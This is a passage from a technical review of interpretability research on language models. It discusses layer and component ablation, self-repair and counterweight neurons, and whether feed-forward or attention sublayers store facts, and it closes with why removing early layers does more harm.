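This is awkward for layer ablation, because deleting a layer sets its contribution to zero. However, the figures come from single components of a small model, and the share may differ for whole layers of a large one.

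Li and Janson themselves treat the problem as a reason to ablate more carefully, and their results on fact recall support this. They repeated the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL, but hid the subject of the sentence with an optimal constant instead of random noise. The important layers then stood out more clearly from the rest. Restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6 percent of the lost probability, whereas with noise no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2 percent. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery fell from 7.0 percent with noise to 1.7 percent with the constant.

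### Self-repair

Ablation can also do too little damage, because later components sometimes change their output in a way that partly makes up for the removed one. McGrath and colleagues (2023) observed this in a language model with 7 billion weights and named it the Hydra effect. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) summarise the effect by saying that ablating one layer causes compensation elsewhere.

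Suppose a component adds 5 to the score of the right answer, a later neuron subtracts 2 in response to that component, and everything else adds 4. The total is 7. Ablating the component also stops the neuron from subtracting, so the total falls to 4. The measured damage is 3, although the component contributed 5. If the neuron had subtracted 5 instead of 2, the measured damage would have been 0, and the component would have seemed to contribute nothing.

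Garg and Beck's own experiments show how hard it can be to interpret a lack of damage. They trained small transformers to continue number sequences, then switched off all eight attention heads in one layer. This disabled the whole layer, because the models had no feed-forward sublayers. On average over the layers, accuracy hardly changed. Other layers may have compensated, each layer may have contributed little, or the average may hide one layer that mattered a great deal.

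In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced some of the compensation to individual neurons. In Pythia-160M, they replaced the output of an attention head just before the last feed-forward sublayer with its output on another text, and compared what each neuron in that sublayer did before and after. The neurons that compensated most had usually counteracted the model's prediction before the replacement, and did so less afterwards. They attributed another part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream and so enlarges what is left if an ablation shortens the stream's vector. They concluded that self-repair was noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

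### Compensation that was there all along

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that some components always oppose others, in proportion to the strength of the others' signal. In their account, an ablation only weakens that signal, and no component reacts to the ablation itself.

Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. The models had to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the claimed fact, such as the city a landmark is in. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers call these neurons the core.

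They varied the core's signal with a dose, λ, instead of deleting the core. At λ = 1, the core has its normal activation, and at λ = −1, it has the activation for the partner statement. At λ = 0, it is halfway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model received.

They then measured how much a later neuron, r, supported the right verdict at each dose. To do so, they replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core adjusted in the same way there, and recorded how far the lead of the right answer over the wrong one fell. A positive value means that the neuron had been helping, and a negative one that it had been getting in the way. The values followed a straight line:

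E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of r's contribution that does not depend on the core, and γ is how strongly r responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call r a counterweight if γ is negative, because r then works against the core, and a relay if γ is positive, because r then passes the core's signal on.

One counterweight is neuron 8773 in the last layer of Mistral-7B (layer 31, counting from 0). For this neuron, own is about −0.39 and γ is about −0.40.

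| Dose λ | Calculation | Contribution to the right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.39 − 0.40 | −0.79 |
| ½ | −0.39 − 0.20 | −0.59 |
| 0 (no signal) | −0.39 − 0 | −0.39 |
| −½ | −0.39 + 0.20 | −0.19 |
| −1 (reversed) | −0.39 + 0.40 | 0.01 |

The neuron counteracted the core even in the intact model, and this effect shrank linearly with the core's signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted the line to the doses 1, 0 and −1 only, and the measurements at the two half doses differed from it by at most about 2 percent of the range of the neuron's contribution. The intermediate doses show no point at which the neuron switches on. A researcher who compared only the intact model with an ablation at λ = 0 would see the neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and might mistake this for a sign that the neuron had started compensating for the ablation.

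A direction here is a single neuron or a similarly small unit that always writes the same vector, in varying amounts. Of the 81 directions tested downstream of the core, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. In GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John, seven of ten attention heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights.

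The account also explains why different ablations give different results. Setting the core to some value v is the same as choosing the dose

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

where m is the midpoint of the core's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the present statement. Say a core neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, so that m is 2. Setting it to 0 on the true statement gives λ = 2 × 2/(1 − 3) = −2, which is well past a full reversal. On the false statement it gives λ = 2 × 2/(3 − 1) = 2, twice the normal signal. Zeroing the neuron would therefore strengthen the very signal it was supposed to remove. The average activation gives a dose of about 0 across many pairs, but it can be far from 0 for any particular pair.

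This makes self-repair less of a threat to ablation research in one respect, because researchers can measure and correct for compensation that follows a simple rule. They may also be able to predict it, since γ tended to be stronger when the vector the core writes aligned more closely with the weights the later component uses to read the stream (rank correlation 0.73).

But the evidence for the rule is narrow. Ahmad and colleagues studied single directions rather than whole layers, on one kind of question and at one token. They chose directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may differ elsewhere. A slightly curved line predicted the half doses better than the straight one, and the response levelled off beyond λ = −1. Deleting a layer removes thousands of such directions at once, which may push many later components outside the range where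 the rule holds.

### Neighbouring layers that partly cancel

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that whole layers oppose each other in unablated models. They recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream over about 100,000 tokens of text and compared these contributions by cosine similarity. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly undid what the previous one had written. The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers. It did not appear between layers further apart, or in GPT-2 and the Phi models.

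A similarity of −0.2 is substantial for vectors with 4,096 numbers, the length in Llama-3.1-8B, because unrelated vectors of that length almost always have a similarity within 0.05 of zero. In OLMo-7B, the opposition was absent after 5 percent of training and had appeared by 21 percent.

To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down, and the next layer's correction grew and shrank almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution completely, the next layer often instead added something in the same direction as the missing vector. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, and that this boost may have a different cause from the correction.

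The next layer's correction is selective. It cancelled some directions in the earlier layer's contribution almost entirely and strengthened others. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer outputs several candidates and the next one removes those that don't fit. For the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might output "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the wrong ones based on the rest of the number. They did not test this directly.

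They also did not delete layers and measure the effect on tasks, so the consequences for layer ablation are inferred. Suppose layer 10 writes (10, 0) and layer 11 writes (−2, 9.8), which gives a cosine similarity of −0.2. Together they add (8, 9.8) to the residual stream. Without layer 11, they add only (10, 0), which lacks layer 11's contribution of 9.8 and keeps 2 units that the model normally removes. Later layers then receive inputs that rarely occur in the intact model, and part of the damage comes from an error that layer 11 would have corrected.

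When layer 10 is deleted, layer 11 no longer has layer 10's output to correct. The scaling experiment suggests that layer 11 would stop writing (−2, 9.8) and correct less, or even replace part of what is missing, so the damage would understate what layer 10 normally does. Two neighbouring layers could therefore contribute equally to a task and still receive very different damage scores.

The same reasoning suggests another possible explanation for why some layers are critical for mathematics. In Llama-3.1-8B, corrections were most frequent on tokens such as numbers, dates and punctuation. A line break received 12.4 corrections on average, compared with 7.6 for the word "sustainability". Mathematical text is full of numbers and symbols, and the layers that Nepal and colleagues found critical in this model, 15 and 18 of 32, are in the part of the network where correction is strongest. Removing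 them may harm mathematics partly because wrong candidates stay in the stream. Nobody has tested this, and it would not explain why these two layers matter so much more than their neighbours.

Cancellation is also a limited explanation. At a similarity of −0.2, the component of one layer's contribution that points against the other's is only a fifth of the contribution's length, so most of what a layer writes does not correct the layer before it.

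### What contrasts between tasks can still show

The best defence of ablation is that researchers can use more than one damage score. If ablation lowers performance by putting the model in unfamiliar internal states or by weakening it generally, it should harm many tasks at once. These explanations become much less likely if damaging one part harms only arithmetic and equally severe damage elsewhere does not affect arithmetic.

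Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether such contrasts exist. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion weights. For each task, they identified the attention heads and feed-forward sublayers that mattered on most examples and set their outputs to zero. They compared how much this harmed performance on the task with how much zeroing the components selected for the other five tasks harmed it.

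The difference was only 0.7 percentage points with one method of selecting components and 5.4 with another. Zeroing these components usually hurt the task more than zeroing random ones did, so they were important, but for tasks in general rather than for that task specifically. A researcher who had tested only one task would have missed this.

When Li and Subramani selected individual neurons instead, the difference rose to 29.4 and 26.8 points. But the neurons were less consistent across examples, and typically only about 4 percent of those that mattered for a single example belonged to the set shared across the task. Among the larger components, addition was an exception. Zeroing the components that mattered for addition but not for the task they compared it with removed 95 percent of the accuracy on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. This gives some support to the view that arithmetic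 depends on a few specialised components, even when those components are larger than neurons.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, made a much larger comparison, with 46 tasks in four domains and six models of 24 to 123 billion weights. For each task, they selected the most important 0.1 percent of feed-forward neurons, using pairs of problems that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They replaced these neurons' activations with those from the other problem in the pair and tested the model on the remaining 45 tasks.

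| Domain of the ablated neurons | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in the domain | Fall in accuracy in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The table contains several double dissociations. Ablating language neurons harmed language tasks and spared reasoning, while ablating formal reasoning neurons did the reverse, so a difference in difficulty between the two domains cannot explain the results. Han and colleagues saw the same contrast in the models' output. The models made grammatical errors but mostly still reasoned well after losing language neurons, whereas they wrote grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions after losing physical reasoning neurons. Replacing activations with zeros or with averages gave similar results, which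 answers much of the worry about the choice of replacement value.

Fact recall was not among the four domains, and the experiment can't distinguish neurons that store something from neurons that give access to it. It also gives little support to deleting whole layers, because the neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers, and only the language neurons were also common near the input. Deleting one of those layers would mix the effects of neurons for different domains, just as it would mix the effects of the components that Merullo and colleagues separated.

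## Whether fact recall depends on feed-forward or attention sublayers

When Jin and colleagues found that feed-forward pruning harmed fact recall more than attention pruning did, they had removed about twice as many feed-forward weights. One layer of Llama-2-7B shows how this imbalance arises:

| Sublayer | Matrices | Weights | Weights lost at 60% pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4 of 4,096 × 4,096 | 67 million | 40 million |
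| Feed-forward | 3 of 4,096 × 11,008 | 135 million | 81 million |

The extra feed-forward weights alone could explain a difference in fact recall. If a layer's facts were spread evenly over all its weights, feed-forward pruning would destroy 40 percent of the facts and attention pruning 20 percent, even though neither type of sublayer was better at storing them. The imbalance is greater in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 14,336 feed-forward neurons per layer and fewer attention weights because several heads share keys and values.

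If researchers removed equal numbers of weights, for example 60 percent of attention's weights and 30 percent of the feed-forward sublayer's, pruning attention might do more damage because it removes a larger share. Researchers could instead prune each type of sublayer until the model predicts ordinary text equally badly, then compare fact recall. They could also train models with different proportions of the two types and measure how much each model stores per weight.

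### How much attention can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much information models store per weight. They trained GPT-2 models of many sizes on invented biographies of up to 20 million people, each with six attributes such as birth date, university and employer. Because they had generated the facts at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to reach its accuracy.

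When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, ordinary models stored about 2 bits per weight, and models without any feed-forward sublayers stored nearly as much. When each fact appeared only 100 times, ordinary models stored about 1 bit per weight, and removing the feed-forward sublayers before training reduced this by a factor of more than 1.5. This suggests that feed-forward sublayers help a model learn facts from fewer examples, but that attention can hold about as much per weight after enough training. Rare facts may therefore depend more on feed-forward sublayers than common ones do.

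In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) found a larger advantage for feed-forward sublayers. They trained small models to memorise about 262,000 random pairs. Each answer was one of 512 numbers, so it took 9 bits to store. In some models, they froze part of the weights at their random starting values.

| Frozen weights | Trainable weights | Accuracy | Bits stored per trainable weight |
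|---|---|---|---|
| None | 790,400 | 100% | 2.98 |
| Feed-forward | 394,880 | 19% | 1.13 |
| Query and key matrices | 724,352 | 69% | 2.25 |

Freezing the feed-forward weights halved the number of trainable weights, so some loss of storage was inevitable. But storage per trainable weight also fell by more than half, which the difference in size can't explain. However, a frozen sublayer still adds the output of its random matrices to the residual stream, and the rest of the model has to compensate for it. Allen-Zhu and Li left the feed-forward sublayers out, which may be why attention did better in their experiment. Dong and colleagues also never froze attention's value matrices, which are where attention is most likely to store facts.

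The same imbalance in size affects a test in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024), which concludes that feed-forward sublayers are necessary for memorising text word for word. With attention frozen, a Pythia model with 160 million weights could still memorise 40 tokens of a repeated passage, about 80 percent of what it memorised with all weights trainable. But feed-forward sublayers hold 35 percent of that model's weights and attention only 17 percent. *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers* (2024) compares small models with equal numbers of weights. Accuracy rose linearly with the number of weights in the attention-only model, but not in the model with a feed-forward sublayer.

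Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, show how attention can store facts. A head's value and output matrices act together as a single matrix W, which can serve as a lookup table:

W = a₁s₁ᵀ + a₂s₂ᵀ + a₃s₃ᵀ + …

Here each s is the vector of a word in the prompt, and each a is the vector the head should output for it. If the word vectors are nearly perpendicular, multiplying W by s₁ gives a₁ plus a little interference from the other terms. Nichani and colleagues prove that the number of associations such a matrix can store is nearly proportional to its number of weights.

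Answering a question takes both a subject, such as "France", and a relation, such as "capital". In a construction by Nichani and colleagues, one attention head raises the scores of everything associated with France, including Paris and the name of its president. Another head raises the scores of Paris, Ottawa and all other capitals. Paris gets the highest score because it is the only answer that both heads raise. Alternatively, attention can pass the subject and relation unchanged to the feed-forward sublayer, which looks up the answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that a single layer can answer every question if it has enough attention weights or enough feed-forward weights. In small trained models, they could reduce the number of one type and increase the other while accuracy stayed near 100 percent, as long as attention remained large enough to pick out the subject and relation from the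 other words.

Wong (2025), in *Paying Attention to Facts*, estimated the capacity of a single attention sublayer. Wong measures a set of facts by its rank, which is roughly the number of independent patterns it contains. In one example, eight facts about three people and two countries have a rank of only 5, partly because two of the people live in the country where they were born. Wong's estimate of what an attention sublayer can hold is

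capacity = d + h · w

where d is the length of the token vectors, h is the number of heads, and w is the inner width of each head's value and output matrices. The largest sublayers Wong trained had d = 6, h = 4 and w = 6, which gives a capacity of 30. When the right answer had to reach a probability of at least 95 percent, a sublayer could memorise sets of facts whose rank was about one to two times its estimated capacity.

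The width of the query and key matrices does not appear in the formula. In the experiments, accuracy rose when Wong narrowed these matrices and widened the value and output matrices without changing the total number of weights. The value and output matrices therefore seem to hold most of the facts, while the query and key matrices determine which words a head draws on.

These models were tiny, with at most 200 facts to learn, and had no feed-forward sublayers, so they had to store the facts in attention. When a model has both types of sublayer, training may favour storing facts in one of them. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) tested whether a transformer would use inserted feed-forward sublayers that already contained facts or memorise the facts in its attention weights. Four restrictions together were enough to make it use the feed-forward sublayers. One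 was freezing the value and output matrices, where Wong found that attention stores most of its facts.

### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared how 17 public models with 124 million to 14 billion weights recall facts. The models were from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families, plus DeepSeek models made by further training Llama or Qwen models. For each model, Choe and colleagues used 100 facts that it could recall correctly.

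Their main test adapted the method of Geva and colleagues (2023). They zeroed the attention or feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token, five layers at a time, and measured what share of the model's 50 top-ranked words was close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share dropped substantially when they zeroed early feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and when they zeroed early attention outputs in most Qwen models. Sublayer size can't explain the Qwen result, since attention sublayers have fewer weights than feed-forward ones.

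A second test gave a different result. Meng and colleagues had restored a clean vector while holding one type of sublayer at its corrupted output. Choe and colleagues repeated this test, but held each type in the layers where its effect was most concentrated. The table shows how much of the restored vector's benefit this removed.

| Model | Benefit lost, attention held | Benefit lost, feed-forward held |
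|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek version of Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, the Qwen models depend on feed-forward sublayers as much as Llama does. Choe and colleagues trust the zeroing test more, because information can bypass a single attention sublayer through other layers, so holding one fixed may have little effect. That is plausible, but zeroing five sublayers in a row may do extra damage by giving the later layers unfamiliar inputs. The share of related words is also only a rough measure of fact recall. There is therefore fairly good evidence that early attention contributes to recall in Qwen models, but weaker evidence that it contributes more than the feed-forward sublayers do.

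Choe and colleagues tested two hypotheses about why the families differ. One was that Qwen models might need attention to assemble subjects that span several tokens. But when they restored internal vectors for 100 facts with single-token subjects, the families still differed.

The other hypothesis was that some feature of the design determines where recall happens. None of the features they compared fits all the models:

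- Feed-forward width: Qwen-2.5-1.5B has 8,960 neurons per layer and relies on attention, while Llama models with 8,192 and 14,336 rely on feed-forward sublayers.
- Number of attention heads: Qwen models with 336 and 1,920 heads in total rely on attention, while GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, does not.
- Shared keys and values: Llama and Qwen models both have them.
- Vocabulary: Llama-3.2-1B has about 128,000 tokens, much closer to Qwen's 152,000 than to the 50,000 of GPT-2 XL, yet it behaves like GPT-2 XL.

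They suspect a combination of design choices and training. Results also varied within model families. Llama-3.2-3B depended on early attention, unlike the other Llama models, and the DeepSeek version of Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results.

### Neurons in both types of sublayer

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared the two types at a finer scale. They divided attention into neurons too, each consisting of one row of a head's value matrix and the matching column of its output matrix. They scored a neuron in either type of sublayer by how much its output v raises the log-probability of the right answer:

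importance = log p(answer | x + v) − log p(answer | x)

Here x is the residual stream just before the addition. For example, a neuron that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.2 scores log 2, or about 0.69.

One study tested Llama-7B and GPT2-large on questions whose answers were languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers or months. Llama-7B has about 352,000 feed-forward neurons, and zeroing the ten highest-scoring ones for each question lowered the average probability of the right answer from 21.5 to 9.2 percent. A given answer therefore depends heavily on a few of these neurons.

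Yu and Ananiadou also found high-scoring neurons in attention sublayers. Related kinds of answers, such as countries and cities, tended to share attention heads, while countries and colours used different ones. They conclude that both feed-forward and attention sublayers store knowledge.

The score alone can't establish where a fact comes from, because a neuron can raise the probability of "Paris" by passing on information that an earlier layer retrieved. Yu and Ananiadou describe such a chain. Feed-forward neurons in early and middle layers activate attention neurons in fairly deep layers, which then activate feed-forward neurons in deep layers. The fact could enter at any of these steps, or each step could supply part of it.

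### Facts or word patterns

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, question whether the neurons that Dai and colleagues found store facts. They applied the same search to grammar, looking for neurons that help BERT choose "this" or "that" before a singular noun and "these" or "those" before a plural one. They found one neuron for the singular in layer 10 and one for the plural in layer 9 (counting from 0). By several measures, grammar was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and both types of neuron were in the topmost layers.

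When Niu and colleagues switched off the plural neuron, BERT gave lower probabilities to words such as "these", "both" and "several". It also gave a lower probability to "scattered", which can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting", but more often appears with plural ones. The neuron seems to track which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. Switching off the neurons rarely changed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms. The largest drop in accuracy was from 100 to 94.8 percent.

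Niu and colleagues also tested the edits of Meng and colleagues, which almost always worked on the targeted wording. After an edit to make Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward sublayers store "token expression patterns" (patterns in which words follow which) that do not amount to knowledge.

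The grammar experiment is a good reason for caution. If the same search finds neurons for plural nouns as readily as for capital cities, finding such neurons does not show that feed-forward sublayers are a special store for facts. The claim that the patterns are not knowledge depends more on how knowledge is defined. A telephone directory stores numbers even though it is of little use for finding a name from a number. A model might likewise store the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada, so editing one would leave the other unchanged.

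### Different symptoms at similar rates

The grammar neurons suggest that damaging feed-forward sublayers should affect more than facts. Roll and colleagues tested how language breaks down after damage to feed-forward or attention sublayers. They damaged each of the seven types of matrix across all layers in models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families.

The damaged models responded to 20 prompts from a test modelled on aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Each prompt tested writing connected text, understanding words and sentences, or repetition. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, such as unclear meaning, missing function words and false starts. Roll and colleagues scored 112,426 responses in total.

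At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 percent of responses after feed-forward damage and in 56.8 percent after attention damage. These rates are close even though a feed-forward matrix usually has more weights than an attention matrix, so zeroing the same percentage removes more of them. In Llama-2-7B, for example, a feed-forward matrix has 45 million weights and an attention matrix has 17 million.

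The mix of symptoms differed more consistently. Feed-forward damage led to more responses with unclear meaning (by 2.2 percentage points), stock phrases (1.7 points) and departures from the topic (1.6 points). Attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and word form. Roll and colleagues measured the Euclidean distance between the two mixes of symptoms as 3.73 points, or 8.05 when they zeroed entire matrices. The difference remained when they compared cases with similar numbers of symptoms, so it does not simply reflect more severe damage.

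Damage to early layers mostly affected meaning and grammar, while fluency problems were most common when the damage was about 60 percent of the way through the model.

The unclear responses fit the idea that feed-forward sublayers supply content, but the test does not measure fact recall. A damaged model that fluently called Rome the capital of France would probably show no symptoms on it.

This limitation also affects the results for larger models. In a model with 7 billion weights, Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms after ablating a single layer. The contrast between the two types returned only when they damaged several layers at once. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in the gate matrices left 41 percent of responses stuck in repetition, compared with 2 percent after damage to key matrices. A model of this size may not need a single ablated layer for fluent language, but it could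 still have lost facts or other abilities. Shrestha and colleagues' models became much worse at mathematics while staying largely fluent.

### Training without some feed-forward sublayers

When researchers remove part of a trained model, the remaining layers have already learned to work with that part. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this by changing the design before training. They left the feed-forward sublayers out of some layers and widened those in the other layers to keep the total number of weights the same.

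For example, their smallest model normally has 12 layers with 4,480 feed-forward neurons each, or 53,760 in all. If only the middle eight layers (3 to 10) have feed-forward sublayers, each of these can have 53,760 / 8 = 6,720 neurons.

The model is trained with this design from the start, so no layer receives inputs unlike those in its training, and there is no damage from removing sublayers to repair. Differences in the number of weights can't explain the results either. The design also tests whether the model can store facts elsewhere when the sublayers that would normally hold them are missing.

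Ikeda and colleagues trained models with 285 million to 1.2 billion weights and 12, 24 or 40 layers. They placed the feed-forward sublayers in 10 to 90 percent of the layers, either near the input, in the middle or near the output. Concentrating them in 10 or 30 percent of the layers made performance worse on nearly all tests. Spreading them over the middle 70 percent worked well at every model size and usually performed better than the standard design.

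For the largest model, the table shows the average change over eight tests, relative to a standard model with the same number of weights.

| Layers with feed-forward sublayers | Average change |
|---|---|
| First 70% | +0.69% |
| Middle 70% | +1.29% |
| Last 70% | +0.52% |

On zsRE, a set of factual questions, the version with feed-forward sublayers in the middle scored 3.06 percent higher than the standard model. Like the averages, this gain is relative, so it would raise a score of 30 to only 30.9. In the 24-layer model, the same arrangement raised the zsRE score by 3.80 percent, while placing the feed-forward sublayers in the first 70 percent of layers lowered it by 0.54 percent.

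Ikeda and colleagues also estimated the importance of each layer's feed-forward sublayer from how much performance fell in models without it. The most important sublayers were in layers 3 to 10 of the 12-layer models, 7 to 18 of the 24-layer models, and 5 to 28 of the 40-layer models. These ranges are approximate because the calculation divides each drop in performance equally among all the missing sublayers.

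Feed-forward sublayers thus seem to matter most in the middle layers, and a model trained without them in its first and last few layers can answer factual questions at least as well. But every layer kept its attention sublayer, so the experiment does not compare the two types. It also doesn't show where a standard model stores facts. A standard model may well store some in its outermost feed-forward sublayers, while a model trained without those sublayers learns the same facts in its middle feed-forward sublayers or in attention.

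## Why removing early layers usually does the most harm

Ikeda and colleagues could leave the feed-forward sublayers out of a model's first few layers because they did so before training. Removing an early layer from a trained model usually does more damage than removing a middle one. This might be because early layers store more of the model's knowledge, or because they come first and all later layers depend on their output. If position is the reason, removing an early layer and removing a deep one could do very different amounts of damage even if both store the same amount of knowledge.

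### Cornerstone layers

In *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi (2024) measured how much the damage varies between layers. They removed attention and feed-forward sublayers from two Llama-3 models and from Mixtral-8x7B, whose feed-forward sublayers each consist of eight alternative blocks, and tested the models on six sets of questions with fixed answer options.

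They rated each sublayer by its Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings fairly among its players:

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S and i) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of sublayers, v(S) is the model's score with only the sublayers in the set S present, and the sum is over every set S that excludes sublayer i. The result is the average amount that i adds to the score, across all possible orders of adding the sublayers to the model.

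Suppose two sublayers do much the same job. The model scores 25 percent with neither, 65 percent with either one, and 70 percent with both. Removing one lowers the score by only 5 points, so ordinary ablation would make both look unimportant. But a sublayer adds 40 points if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 22.5, the average of the two. The two Shapley values add up to 45 points, the full gain from having both sublayers.

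Llama-3-8B has 64 sublayers, too many to test every combination. Zhang and colleagues therefore removed at most four neighbouring sublayers at a time, so their estimates miss any overlap between distant sublayers. Three sublayers stood out in each model, and the researchers call these cornerstone layers.

| Model | Share of total Shapley value held by the top three | Average drop, one cornerstone removed | Average drop, one other sublayer removed |
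|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

Both sublayers of layer 0 are cornerstones in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. The only other cornerstone is the feed-forward sublayer of layer 1 in the 8B model and of layer 3 in the 70B model.

At least four explanations for such results do not require early layers to store knowledge. The table compares them with the view that the harm comes from losing stored knowledge.

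| Explanation | Why early deletions do more damage | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Early layers store knowledge | Fact recall suffers more than tasks that supply the facts |
| Cascade | An early deletion alters the input of more layers | Damage declines steadily with depth, on all tasks |
| Size | Early layers change the stream more, relative to its length | Damage shifts if a design stops the stream from growing |
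| Preparation | The first layers turn tokens into vectors that later layers can use | Only the first few layers are critical, and running them in the wrong order is also very harmful |
| Single weight | A few early weights affect the whole model | Zeroing one such weight does great damage by itself |

The cornerstone results fit the content explanation poorly. Removing a cornerstone layer usually lowered the Llama models' accuracy to chance, whatever the test. BoolQ, one of the tests, supplies a passage for the model to answer from, so losing stored facts should have lowered accuracy on it much less.

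### How an error spreads

The cascade explanation, which is why Gromov and colleagues expected deep layers to be safer to delete, follows from the residual equation. Let δ(ℓ) be the amount by which x(ℓ), the input of layer ℓ, changes after a researcher deletes layer s. Just after the gap, the difference is the missing contribution:

δ(s+1) = −f(x(s), θ(s))

This difference stays in the stream and also changes what each later layer adds:

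δ(ℓ+1) = δ(ℓ) + [f(x(ℓ) + δ(ℓ), θ(ℓ)) − f(x(ℓ), θ(ℓ))]

Suppose the part in square brackets is never longer than 5 percent of δ(ℓ). The error can then grow by up to 5 percent at each layer. In a 32-layer model, deleting layer 1 leaves 30 later layers, so the error can reach 1.05³⁰ ≈ 4.3 times its original length, while deleting layer 28 leaves only three, so it can reach 1.05³ ≈ 1.2 times. This difference does not depend on what either layer stores. The figures are upper limits, because later layers may also shrink an error, as happens in self-repair.

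In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B as it processed GSM8K problems, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed later contributions a great deal, while skipping one in the second half changed them little. Removing a late layer therefore usually does less harm both because fewer layers follow it and because the layers that follow depend on it less.

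The contrast was sharper when Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the earlier tokens of a text and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for some layers at the very top. But layers in the second half were about as important as the others for predicting the current token. The researchers conclude that the second half mainly refines the probabilities for the next word and computes little that the model reuses.

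### How much each layer adds

Most current language models normalise the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself. This design, known as Pre-LN, lets the stream grow. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) shows that if every layer adds a vector of length 1 in an unrelated direction, the squared lengths add up, so the stream has a length of about √L after L layers.

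The table compares a layer that comes after four others with one that comes after 64.

| | Early layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the stream before the layer | √4 = 2 | √64 = 8 |
| Length of the layer's contribution | 1 | 1 |
| Change in the stream's direction | 27° | 7° |

The next sublayer normalises its input, so it responds mainly to the direction of the residual stream. Deleting the early layer turns that input by 27 degrees, compared with only 7 degrees for the deep layer. But both layers' contributions have the same length in the final sum, so their direct effects on the model's output may be similar. On this account, deleting the early layer does more damage because the layers in between all work on a more distorted input. This matches what Csordás and colleagues found for the current token and for later layers.

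Layers in real models add vectors of different lengths. A model could learn to add longer vectors in its deep layers, although the usual training methods discourage the large weights this requires. In Llama-3.1-70B, the length of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream was fairly steady in the first half, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers.

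In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) argue that Pre-LN is the root cause of weak deep layers. They prove that the variance of values in the residual stream grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with the number of layers. Their proof implies that very deep layers do almost nothing only if this growth reaches the exponential upper bound, so the proof alone does not show how weak the deep layers of a real model are.

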